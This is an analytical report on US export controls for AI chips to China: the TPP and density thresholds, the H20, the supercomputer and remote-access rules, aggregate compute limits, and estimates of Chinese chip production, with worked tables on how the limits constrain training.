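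A fixed limit on the speed of links between chips becomes more restrictive as chips get faster. In tensor parallelism, the ratio of communication time to arithmetic time is 1.5 times as high for the A800 as for the A100, and 2.25 times as high for the H800 as for the H100. But a developer can avoid most of the slowdown by dividing the work differently, as DeepSeek did when it trained V3 without tensor parallelism.

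The rule also allowed slicing in the strict sense, because chips that scored below 4,800 could have links of any speed. Four chips, each with a quarter of the H100's arithmetic speed and the same link speed as the H100, would together have matched its peak throughput without a licence and had four times its total link capacity. The manufacturer would have had to put them on separate circuit boards because, according to CSET, the rules have since 2022 added up the performance of all the chips on one board.

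### October 2023: total performance and density

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023) removed the link limit and added a limit on performance density. In one reply to public comments, BIS described the link limit as retained, but the new thresholds do not contain one. BIS had concluded that some uncontrolled chips were almost as useful for training AI models as the controlled ones. It meant the density limit to stop buyers from "purchasing a larger number of smaller datacenter AI chips" with the same combined computing power.

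The rule replaced the earlier score with a more precise definition:

TPP = 2 × multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions × bit length

The factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately, as manufacturers usually do in their speed figures. If a chip supports several number formats, its TPP is the highest value among them. The H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 in both 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic, because halving the length of the numbers doubles its speed.

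performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

CSET explains that the area includes all processor dies with modern, non-planar transistors, usually those made with processes of 16 nm or smaller. Caches on those dies count, but separate memory stacks do not. The H100 has a density of 19.45, which implies an area of about 814 mm².

The thresholds are in entry 3A090 of the US export control list. The table shows how they apply to data-centre chips going to China.

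| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Notify BIS 25 days in advance |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Notify BIS 25 days in advance |

BIS may refuse an export after notification. A chip outside all four rows needs no licence under this entry, though other rules may still apply.

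CSET suggests that BIS did not simply lower the performance limit from 4,800 to 1,600 because a lower limit alone would also have covered discontinued data-centre chips and consumer gaming chips, which the government did not want to control. Density separates new chips from old ones because newer designs and manufacturing processes fit more arithmetic into the same area.

Goujon and Kleinhans (2023), in *All In*, an analysis from the research firm Rhodium Group, give the TPP and density of several chips. Applying the thresholds to their figures gives these results:

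| Chip | TPP | Performance density | Paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 19.45 | 3A090.a |
| AMD MI250 | 5,792 | 3.76 | 3A090.a, because of TPP |
| Nvidia A100 and A800 | 4,992 | 6.04 | 3A090.a |
| Google TPU v4 | 4,400 | 7.81 | 3A090.a, because of density |
| Nvidia L40 | 2,896 | 4.76 | 3A090.b |
| Nvidia V100 | 2,000 | 2.45 | Neither |

The density limit of 5.92 is just below the A100's 6.04. The H800 has the H100's arithmetic speed, so it also fell under 3A090.a. On 23 October 2023, about seven months after Nvidia announced the H800, the government ordered the company to stop exporting it.

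The rule also extended the licence requirement to 43 more countries and to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, which could otherwise have gathered controlled chips in data centres abroad. CSET notes that Chinese companies could still rent these chips from foreign cloud providers.

### What happens when a maker cuts up an H100?

Suppose a manufacturer divides the H100's design into equal pieces and sells each as a separate data-centre chip. Each piece has less computing power but is proportionally smaller, so its performance density stays at 19.45. The table applies if every piece keeps links of at least 600 GB per second.

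| Pieces | TPP of each | Area of each | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,832 | 814 mm² | Licence | Licence |
| 4 | 3,958 | 204 mm² | No licence | Licence |
| 9 | 1,759 | 90 mm² | No licence | Licence |
| 10 | 1,583 | 81 mm² | No licence | No licence |

Under the 2022 rule, four pieces were enough to escape the licence requirement, while the 2023 rule raised the number to ten. A manufacturer can still slice a chip under the density limit, but the pieces must be much smaller, and each of the ten needs its own circuit board. At $2,000 of server and network equipment per chip, the low figure in the earlier worked example, ten chips would need $20,000 of equipment.

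The other way to avoid a licence is to lower the density by spreading the same amount of arithmetic over a larger area. The next table compares three designs just below the thresholds.

| TPP per chip | Density | Chips to match one H100 | Silicon to match one H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just under 1,600 | 19.45, like the H100 | 9.9 | 814 mm² |
| Just under 2,400 | Just under 3.2 | 6.6 | about 4,950 mm² |
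| Just under 4,800 | Just under 1.6 | 3.3 | about 9,900 mm² |

Fewer chips therefore require more silicon, up to twelve times as much as in one H100. At CSET's 2020 estimate of $238 for a die of about 600 mm², 4,950 mm² of silicon would cost about $2,000 and 9,900 mm² about $3,900, compared with the H100's price of about $26,000. Limited factory capacity may matter more than the cost, because making low-density chips uses capacity that could otherwise go to faster ones.

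Gaming chips could allow a developer to use fewer, denser chips. A chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres needs no licence under 3A090 if its TPP is below 4,800, whatever its performance density. Just over three chips just under that limit could match an H100's peak throughput. Training a large model on them would be difficult, however, because consumer cards usually have little memory and slow links. According to CSET, BIS could treat a card with an added high-bandwidth connector as a data-centre chip. The rule therefore still controls gaming chips' links indirectly, though it sets no numerical limit on link speed.

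### Why the H20 passed

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay just below the 2023 thresholds. According to IFP, it performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 2,368, about 1% below the 2,400 threshold. If its die has the same area as the H100's, its density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold for chips with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400. A manufacturer can reach such a low density by switching off many of the arithmetic units on a large die.

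A buyer needs 6.7 H20s to match the peak throughput of one H100. According to the earlier figures from Epoch AI, H20s cost about three times as much as H100s for the same peak performance. The 2023 rule therefore made it expensive for buyers who mainly needed arithmetic throughput to use many slower chips instead of fewer faster ones.

The rule did not limit link speed, so Nvidia could give the H20 the H100's full 900 GB per second. The H20 therefore has far more link speed relative to its arithmetic speed than the H100 does. In the earlier Llama 3 70B example, communication would take no longer than arithmetic in a tensor group of up to about 87 H20s, compared with 13 H100s. But a standard H20 server has only eight chips, so a group that large would need a much larger scale-up domain.

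The rule did not limit memory bandwidth either, because it was aimed at training. IFP explains that when the government wrote the controls, inference (running finished models) was a small part of developing frontier AI. That changed when developers began to use large amounts of model-generated text for reinforcement learning and as training data. Generating text depends heavily on memory bandwidth, and IFP cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that the H20 is about 20% faster at inference than the H100.

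IFP estimates that by April 2025 the Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered $16 billion worth of H20s, or about 1.3 million chips. IFP calls this more than six times the size of Colossus, xAI's cluster of 200,000 GPUs, but that is a comparison of chip counts. Measured by TPP, 1.3 million H20s equal about 200,000 H100s, roughly the size of Colossus, but for inference, where the H20 has an estimated 20% advantage, they equal about 1.6 million H100s.

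IFP, which was campaigning to stop the shipments, proposed two alternative changes to the rule. BIS could add memory bandwidth as a third measure, or it could restrict any data-centre chip packaged with a type of high-bandwidth memory that already needed a licence when sold separately. The first option would make the threshold easier to adjust over time, and the second would reuse existing definitions.

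### The 2025 restriction and the limit on supercomputers

The government stopped exports of the H20 in April 2025 with a separate rule that limits whole clusters. This rule restricts exports of chips for use in a "supercomputer" in China, even if the chips are below the 3A090 thresholds. Under the rule, a supercomputer is a system that can perform at least 100 PFLOP/s in 64-bit arithmetic or 200 PFLOP/s in 32-bit arithmetic within a space of 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres).

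IFP calculates that about 2,700 H20s reach the 32-bit limit. To stay below it, the three Chinese companies would have had to divide their order among almost 500 clusters. The calculation uses the H20's speed in TF32, a faster but less precise format. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the H20 performs 44 trillion operations per second instead of 74 trillion, so it would take about 4,500 chips to reach the limit. The order would still have filled about 300 clusters.

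Unlike the chip thresholds, this rule applies directly to slicing, because it adds up the performance of all the chips in a system. But it counts only the chips within a given space. IFP estimates that 2,700 H20s with standard spacing take up about 15,300 cubic feet. A builder who spread them over almost three times that space could stay below the limit everywhere in the building, but would need longer cables. The rule also doesn't address whether several systems in different buildings could train one model together.

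Enforcement depends on what the exporter knows about how the buyer will use the chips. IFP argues that Tencent had probably already built a supercomputer with H20s, because training its Hunyuan-Large model on fewer than 2,700 of them would have taken four to nine months. IFP considers it unlikely that the training took that long. The evidence is circumstantial, because Tencent's published instructions mention H20s only for fine-tuning.

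Shortly after IFP published its analysis, Nvidia disclosed that the government had told it H20 exports violated the supercomputer rule. BIS can impose a licence requirement like this by writing to a single company, which is much faster than issuing a new regulation. The requirement applied to the H20 itself, so Nvidia could not avoid it by selling the chips in smaller lots. IFP still called for a general rule on inference chips, because a letter covers only the immediate case.

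### January 2026: memory bandwidth and a share of US sales

In January 2026 the US government relaxed its policy on much faster chips than the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the normal refusal of licences for China with case-by-case review for chips that meet two limits:

- TPP below 21,000
- total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second

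BIS names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so its TPP is about three quarters of the limit. The policy covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS still normally refuses licences for shipments from other countries and for Chinese companies' data centres abroad.

A chip's TPP can depend on the number format. By the figures used earlier, the B30A that Nvidia had planned for China would have a TPP of about 18,000 in 8-bit arithmetic but about 27,000 in 4-bit arithmetic. The higher figure counts, so the B30A would exceed the limit because of its 4-bit performance, even though few developers used 4-bit arithmetic for large-scale training in 2025.

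Export rules now limit memory bandwidth too, but buyers can combine bandwidth across chips just as they can combine processing power. Three or four chips just below the bandwidth limit would match one Nvidia Rubin, for which published figures range from 19.2 to 22 TB per second. Matching Rubin's peak 8-bit throughput would take about seven chips just below the TPP limit, or about nine H200s. The two limits therefore leave buyers closer to the newest chips' performance in generating text than in training. The H200's cost penalty for training is smaller when compared with the older B300, at about 50% by IFP's earlier estimate.

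The rules still do not limit the speed of links between chips. An exporter must report link speed, memory capacity and power use, and an independent American laboratory must check the specifications on a sample from each shipment before export. These tests would reveal a chip that is faster than its maker claims, but they do not restrict how well the buyer can connect the chips.

The policy also limits the quantity of chips exported, but not the size of a cluster. For each product, the total TPP exported to China and Macau may be at most 50% of the total TPP shipped to customers in the United States since the product's launch. The rule's introduction describes the cap as a share of units shipped, which gives the same limit for a product with a single TPP rating.

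If a million H200s had gone to American customers, for example, the cap would allow exports of 500,000 to China, enough for 30 clusters as large as the one Meta used for Llama 3, which had 16,384 H100s. The cap applies to each product separately and rises with American sales, so more units of a chip can be exported to China if it sells well in the United States. The cap does not limit how many chips one Chinese company may buy or connect.

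Other conditions may restrict supply more than the cap does. The exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from equally or more advanced chips for American users. Because factories cannot meet demand, this could be a strict limit. The buyer must also screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and military users are prohibited from using them.

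Meeting these conditions does not guarantee an exporter a licence. BIS expected about 100 additional applications a year, but this is not an estimate of how many chips it would approve or how many chips Chinese companies would receive.

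## Can a limit on total computing power replace a limit on each chip?

An aggregate limit applies to the combined TPP of a group of chips. Under the US export regulations (reproduced by CustomsMobile), licence applicants calculate this total by adding the TPP of each chip. Four chips with a TPP of 4,000 each therefore count the same as one with a TPP of 16,000, so buying slower chips doesn't allow more peak throughput under the limit. Slower chips often provide less useful computing in total, because utilisation tends to fall when a developer splits a training run across more chips.

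A limit on total computing power is harder to apply than a limit on each chip. A chip's TPP can be calculated from its data sheet, but a total also depends on who is using the chips, which other chips they are using and which of those chips the rule counts.

### The November 2026 rule

By the mid-2020s, Chinese companies could not legally buy Nvidia's best chips, but apparently could legally rent time on them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips while data centres in the region sold computing to Chinese customers. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026, restricts this business. It is an interim final rule, so it already applies, although the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

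A supplier needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies from certain countries. A company counts as being from one of these countries if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters there, so a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese group counts as Chinese. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists Macau and 24 countries, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS reviews applications for these licences case by case, but normally refuses licences for direct sales of the fastest chips to China.

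The rule still applies after delivery. If a data centre later starts supplying more than 12 million TPP to a Chinese company, its owner or operator needs a licence, even if they played no part in the original export. If a data centre was already doing so when BIS published the rule, its owner or operator has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one.

The limit covers a single data centre or several "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities with network connections that let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Digital links are enough, so the sites can be far apart. Katten's summary joins the three features with "or" instead of "and". The difference could matter for low-communication training, because two sites that exchange model weights every half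 hour are working on the same task, but each may schedule its own work and store its own data. Such sites are more likely to count as linked if they need only one of the features.

The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content for shoppers and social media users. The data centre must provide the computing only for this purpose, and the supplier must report the customer, the aggregate TPP and the checks it made. A system that generates text, images or software does not qualify. Katten notes that the exception may contradict the rule's introduction, under which operators serving recommender systems can continue for 90 days but then need a licence.

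Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a supplier must also find out how the data centre checks its own customers, and whether people or companies in the listed countries own or control any of them. If the data centre can't or won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. The supplier must also consider indirect use, because a European company that rents chips to train a model for a Chinese company, or provides models to one, can bring the data centre under the rule.

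A separate part of the rule requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their total computing power. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt, but their suppliers must send BIS monthly reports. According to the National Law Review (2026), these reports list each product's TPP and quantity, the parties, and the parties' ultimate parents. The reports would help BIS locate large numbers of chips, which it must do to enforce a limit on total computing power.

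### How much computing does the limit allow?

Because TPP includes the bit length, dividing 12,000,000 by 16 gives 750,000 trillion FLOP/s, or 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, in 16-bit arithmetic. That is the peak throughput of about 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, they would perform

7.5 × 10¹⁷ × 0.4 × 90 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

in 90 days. This is roughly a tenth of Epoch AI's estimate for the training of GPT-4, the model that OpenAI released in 2023. The 405-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples would take almost four years.

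The limit applies to the speed of computing, so a developer can still do more computation by running the chips for longer. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s had an aggregate TPP of about 32 million, 2.7 times the limit, and needed about 54 days for V3's main training. At the same speed per chip, a cluster just under the limit would need almost five months, so the limit would delay a run of that size more than prevent it.

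The next table shows how many chips of each kind fit within the limit, using the performance figures given earlier. Rubin's TPP is based on its 8-bit speed.

| Chip | TPP | Most chips within the limit | Combined 16-bit peak (PFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | about 140,000 | 85 | 340 |
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 757 | 749 |
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 | 750 |
| Nvidia L40 | 2,896 | 4,143 | 750 |

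The H100, A100 and L40 clusters have the same combined peak, although an L40 is more than five times slower than an H100. Rubin is different because its 8-bit arithmetic is more than four times as fast as its 16-bit arithmetic, and TPP counts whichever format gives the higher result. Under the same limit, a developer who trains in 16-bit numbers therefore gets more than twice as much throughput from H100s as from Rubins. The H100s would also have more total memory bandwidth, which helps with generating text. They would have 36% more if a Rubin has 22 TB per second and 55% more if it has 19.2 (both figures have been published). For some uses, an aggregate limit in TPP favours many older chips over a few new ones.

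The limit will also affect smaller installations as chips improve. One rack of 72 Rubin chips has a TPP of about 10 million, so a customer can rent one rack, but renting a second would exceed the limit.

### Do the slowest chips count?

The licence requirement applies to chips in entry 3A090 of the control list, to computers that contain them, and to related items. Morrison Foerster names only one exclusion from 3A090, for high-bandwidth memory. The requirement therefore covers both the fastest processors, in 3A090.a, such as the H100, and the slower ones, in 3A090.b, such as the L40.

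Chips below both sets of thresholds need no licence under the rule. They include the V100 and gaming chips with a TPP below 4,800. The H20 is also exempt if its die is as large as the H100's. A third-country data centre that used only these chips could serve Chinese companies on any scale. About 5,070 H20s would match the peak throughput of the largest permitted H100 cluster, and 50,000 would have almost ten times as much. The older limit on supercomputers would not restrict such a data centre, because it applies to systems in China.

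Data centres that mix different kinds of chips are harder to judge. Suppose a Chinese company rents 700 H100s, with an aggregate TPP of 11.1 million, and 5,000 H20s, with another 11.8 million. The H100s alone are below the limit, but all the chips together have almost twice the TPP it allows. The law firms describe the threshold in terms of access to aggregate TPP in general, which could include both kinds of chips.

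Two pieces of evidence suggest that the new rule counts only the chips in 3A090. BIS says it aims to restrict access to "significant volumes of advanced SI semiconductors". (SI stands for "Super Intelligence", the term US regulations now use for AI.) An earlier BIS rule also limited a company's aggregate TPP in certain places and counted only chips that met the 3A090.a thresholds, according to the text on CustomsMobile. Neither settles the meaning of the new rule, so a data centre operator who relied on this narrower reading would be taking a legal risk.

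On either reading, the aggregate limit depends on the limits for single chips. It removes the incentive to replace H100s with A100s or L40s, but leaves the incentive to use chips just below the thresholds. By the earlier calculations, replacing each H100 would take about ten of these chips if they are small and dense, or about seven if they resemble the H20. To remove that incentive too, BIS would have to count every chip that can train a model, including consumer cards and discontinued products that it has tried to leave uncontrolled.

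### Can a customer split its computing among sites or companies?

Dividing the work among several data centres could get around a limit on each one. The definition of linked data centres prevents this when one operator runs the sites as a single pool. The definition is less effective when a customer rents from unrelated operators and connects the sites with its own software, because the operators may not know about each other.

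Low-communication training makes it technically possible to split a training run across separate clusters. A cluster of 757 H100s has about 60 terabytes of memory, roughly nine times what a copy of the 405-billion-parameter model needs. Eight such clusters could each train a copy and exchange weights only occasionally. By Epoch AI's earlier estimate, splitting a run into eight groups takes 1.5 times as much compute, so the eight clusters would train about 5.3 times as fast as one. In 90 days they could do the equivalent of about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of ordinary training, more than half the estimated training compute of GPT-4.

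An older rule already covers some of these arrangements. Holland & Knight reports that, according to BIS, the rule requires a licence when a Chinese company is the only or main remote user of a data centre, meaning that it uses more than half of the computing. If the company rents 600 of a data centre's 1,000 H100s, it uses only 9.5 million TPP but is still the main user. Splitting would therefore work best in large data centres with many other customers, where the company's share stays below half.

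A group of companies could also divide the computing among themselves. Summaries of the rule differ on whether the 12 million TPP limit applies to each company or to all companies from the listed countries together. Holland & Knight refers to access by "entities" in the plural, while Katten describes computing for "a" company and advises operators to keep a total for each customer group. Ten unrelated Chinese companies could each rent 700 H100s from one data centre under a per-company limit, but the second customer would put the data centre over a combined limit.

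A limit for each company would need careful checks on ownership, since a developer could rent through subsidiaries or resellers. The rule addresses this by referring to ultimate parents and indirect access, but the operator may have to rely on what the customer discloses.

### Earlier and proposed limits

The best-known earlier attempt was the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published in January 2025 as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It would have required a licence for the most advanced chips worldwide and divided countries into three groups. Eighteen allies could have received unlimited numbers of chips, while China and other countries under US arms embargoes would normally have received none.

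Every other country had a default allocation of 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, according to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025). A government that made security commitments to the United States could get up to twice as much. Because the allocation counted TPP, a country could choose between a few fast chips and many slower ones, as long as the rule covered both. But the allocation did not limit how much of the total went into one cluster.

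Small buyers could use a low-volume exception, which Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) says was limited to 26.9 million TPP per recipient per year, about 1,700 H100s. Enforcing that limit depended on knowing who controlled each recipient, since ten under common control could otherwise have collected about 17,000 H100s in a year. Large cloud companies could instead apply for a general authorisation, but had to keep at least 75% of their controlled computing in the United States and allied countries, and could place no more than 7% in any one other country. These percentages limited where a company could put its chips but did not cap its total.

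BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and it formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. The country allocations therefore provide no evidence on whether governments and companies could comply with such a system or evade it.

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report any computing cluster with a total theoretical capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI. The definition covered machines in one data centre with network links above 100 gigabits per second, regardless of how fast each chip was. Many slow chips in one building would have counted, but might not have if they were split between two buildings far apart. The order also didn't specify the length of the numbers used in the operations, so about 100,000 H100s reached the threshold in 16-bit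 arithmetic and about 50,000 in 8-bit arithmetic. TPP avoids this problem by taking that length into account.

Some proposed international treaties express their limits in H100 equivalents. One H100 equivalent is the performance of one H100, so a limit in these units works like a limit on aggregate TPP if performance means peak throughput. A 2025 draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, would place groups of chips above 16 H100 equivalents under international monitoring. About 107 H20s would reach that level. A threshold this low makes it harder to split a large run into unmonitored pieces, but it would apply to many universities and small companies.

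The table converts all these limits into H100s, using a TPP of 15,832 for each chip.

| Limit | Aggregate TPP | H100 equivalents | Applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | about 1.6 billion in 16-bit arithmetic | about 100,000 | One data centre; reporting only | Revoked |
| Diffusion Rule, default allocation | 790 million | about 50,000 | One country | Rescinded |
| Diffusion Rule, low-volume exception | 26.9 million a year | about 1,700 | One recipient | Rescinded |
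| November 2026 rule | 12 million | about 760 | One data centre or several linked ones | In force |
| Draft treaty | about 250,000 | 16 | One group of chips; monitoring | Proposal |

The limit on rented computing is less than half of what one recipient could have bought in a year under the low-volume exception. But the two applied to different customers, because the exception was not meant for Chinese companies.

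### The work of keeping track

A chip maker can compare a product with the single-chip thresholds before selling it, but under the November 2026 rule, suppliers and data centres have to keep checking who uses the chips. Katten advises them to find out who owns each customer, ask what the computing is for, and add up the customer's computing across linked sites. It also recommends contracts that allow audits and let the operator cut off a customer who breaks the rules. Lenders may need similar checks, because losing a large Chinese customer could affect a data centre's ability to repay its debts.

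Suppliers that need no licence must still warn recipients that a later change of use could require one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The warning makes it harder for data centre owners to claim they did not know about the rule, but suppliers may have no reliable way to see how owners use the chips years later.

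These checks also affect customers' privacy. A data centre may have to give its chip supplier information about who owns its customers, most of whom have no connection with China. The operator also has to ask about a customer's business to find out whether the customer is training a model for someone else. According to these law firms' accounts, the rule doesn't require the operator to inspect the customer's data or model. That protects confidential work but makes it easier for a customer to give a false answer.

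The low limit adds to the burden. Two racks of Rubin chips are enough to exceed 12 million TPP, whereas a threshold of 100,000 H100s would affect only a few companies. But the limit applies only to computing for companies from the listed countries. A data centre without such customers can be any size, though most of its compliance effort would go into showing that it has none.

### Responses from the government and industry lawyers

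BIS calls the rule a "logical extension of existing controls". If a Chinese company is not allowed to buy a cluster of H100s because of what it could do with them, letting it rent the same cluster in Malaysia defeats the purpose of the ban. In its press release, BIS (2026) says the rule will keep companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. It also says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale interprets this unusual statement as a sign that government agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule.

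Law firms that advise affected companies have focused on practical and legal problems. Morrison Foerster says the key issues for industry to raise in its comments include the size of the threshold and the method of adding up TPP. It also calls some of BIS's claims about past rentals contestable. The *National Law Review* blog post that describes the growth of renting in Southeast Asia is more critical. BIS now reads a 2023 rule on exports "for an entity" in China as having covered some rentals all along, although the rule did not mention them. Companies that believed their rentals were legal could therefore have broken the rules. BIS encourages them to report themselves.

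WilmerHale also questions whether BIS has the authority to regulate the service of renting out computing power. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS said in 2009 and 2014 that export rules did not cover this service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS later supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would have extended its powers, apparently because it thought its existing powers were not enough. The new rule avoids part of this objection by regulating the chips inside the data centre and treating a change in their use as a transfer. If a court rejected that approach, it could strike down the limit on rented computing and leave the thresholds for shipping chips to China in force.

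## How much do chip performance controls still restrain training?

The argument that buyers can get around a limit on single chips assumes that enough slower chips can do the work of faster ones, that the extra cost is bearable, and that buyers can get enough chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made this argument in a podcast interview quoted in ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. He called AI "a parallel computing problem" and asked why China, where he said energy is free, couldn't just combine four or ten times as many chips. Huang isn't a neutral judge, because Nvidia loses sales under the controls, but Huawei bases its strategy on similar reasoning. Huawei expects China to lag in manufacturing processes for a long time and plans to combine the chips it can make into very large systems.

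The evidence mostly supports the first premise, and supports the second for chips that are not too far behind. The third premise is much weaker, at least for chips China makes itself.

### Can slower chips do the same work?

DeepSeek and Huawei have trained large models on chips that were slower or had weaker links between them, but their clusters had only about 2,000 to 8,000 chips. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, claims to have trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether Meituan's claim is technically plausible.

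ChinaTalk gives three reasons why a country with many weak chips would fall behind one with fewer strong chips and the same total throughput. Comparisons based on 8-bit speed leave out the speed that new chips gain from 4-bit arithmetic. Older chips have less memory bandwidth, so they spend more time waiting for data when they generate text. A cluster of weak chips also has to send more data between chips.

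The first two reasons show that comparisons can overrate weak chips, but they don't rule out combining them. The point about memory also doesn't apply to every slow chip, since the H20 and the Ascend 950DT have a lot of memory bandwidth for their arithmetic speed. The third reason is sound, but ChinaTalk overstates it by arguing that late updates can keep a model from learning properly. In ordinary training, the chips wait for one another before each update, so slow links lengthen training without changing the result. Crashes and poor software are a more serious threat, as DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Ascends showed.

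Epoch AI is also cautious about Huawei's largest systems. An Atlas 950 SuperPoD connects 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system. Each chip can send 1 TB per second into this network, but data for a distant chip passes through shared links that may be congested. A developer would therefore have to keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips, and a large training run's efficiency would depend heavily on software. Huawei hasn't published measurements of how fast distant chips can exchange data.

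That software may be improving. ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* reports that DeepSeek has worked with Huawei's chips for more than a year and has released tools to help other developers use them. Liao argues in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment* that analysts should judge Chinese computing by what whole systems can do. That is reasonable, but it leaves open how many such systems China can build.

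### How much time does a cost penalty represent?

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used in frontier training grows about fivefold a year. A developer whose chips cost 1.5 times as much for the same useful computing can afford a run two thirds as large as a rival with the same budget. At that growth rate, the largest runs were two thirds of their present size about three months ago. In general,

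delay in months = 12 × log(cost penalty) ÷ log(yearly growth)

The table applies this formula to several cost penalties. The last column shows how the delay lengthens if growth slows to threefold a year.

| Comparison | Cost penalty | Delay at fivefold growth | Delay at threefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| B30A and B300, 8-bit | 1.24 | 2 months | 2 months |
| H200 and B300, 8-bit | 1.5 | 3 months | 4 months |
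| Ascend 950DT and B300, 8-bit, chip prices only | 2.25 | 6 months | 9 months |
| Ascend 950DT and B300, 4-bit, chip prices only | 3.4 | 9 months | 13 months |
| H200 and B300, 4-bit training on the B300 | 4 | 10 months | 15 months |
| CSET's 2020 estimate for much older chips | 10 | 17 months | 25 months |

The figures for the Ascend 950DT are rough. Epoch AI assumes that the chip costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At IFP's price of $53,000 for the B300, the 8-bit penalty would fall from 2.25 to 1.7. Neither penalty includes the network or the lower utilisation that Epoch AI expects from Huawei's software.

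A three-month delay is a weak restraint, and Chinese government subsidies might shorten it. IFP assumes subsidies of up to $15 billion in its H200 scenarios. But a fixed performance limit becomes more restrictive over time, because the permitted chip stays the same while unrestricted chips provide more and more computing per dollar.

These calculations assume equal budgets, but US cloud companies invest seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, according to *China's AI Chip Deficit* by McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Combined with a cost penalty of 1.5, that gap would amount to a lag of about 17 months. But McGuire attributes the low Chinese spending mainly to a lack of chips to buy, so money may not be the main limit.

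### How many chips can China make?

The supply of imported chips has depended more on government decisions than on manufacturing capacity. Chinese companies had ordered an estimated 1.3 million H20s by April 2025, so slicing with chips just below the threshold was possible on a large scale for as long as the US and Chinese governments both allowed the trade.

For chips made in China, the limit is factory output. The table compares estimates of that output, measured in computing power rather than the number of chips.

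| Estimate | Comparison | 2025 | 2026 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFP | China with the United States | 1–4% | 1–2% | – |
| McGuire, median assumptions | Huawei with Nvidia | under 3% | – | 1% in 2027 |
| McGuire, high assumptions | Huawei with Nvidia | 5% | 4% | 2% in 2027 |
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | Huawei with Nvidia | – | under 4% | – |
| Epoch AI, Chinese high-bandwidth memory only | Huawei with Nvidia | – | about 0.5% | about 1% in 2028 |

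IFP based its figures on China's capacity to make processor dies and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). McGuire assumed a number of chips for each year and multiplied it by the performance per chip given in Huawei's and Nvidia's published plans. Epoch AI estimated how many chips Huawei's memory supply could support, then converted them into H100 equivalents based on their 8-bit or 16-bit speed. Its estimates for 2026 are 880,000 H100 equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia.

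IFP and McGuire both argue for keeping strict controls, but Epoch AI's separate calculation gives similar shares. Comparing only Huawei and Nvidia leaves out other Chinese and American chipmakers. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power made in China, so including its Chinese rivals would raise the 2026 share from just under 4% to about 5%. Including Google's and Amazon's chips would lower it again.

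The estimates differ more on the number of chips. In June 2025, the US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips that year, while people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire deliberately assumed a high figure of 800,000, and Epoch AI now estimates that Huawei did make that many. Early forecasts seem to have underestimated Huawei badly. Its share of computing power was still small, because Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips that year, most of them much faster.

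### Why memory is the tightest limit

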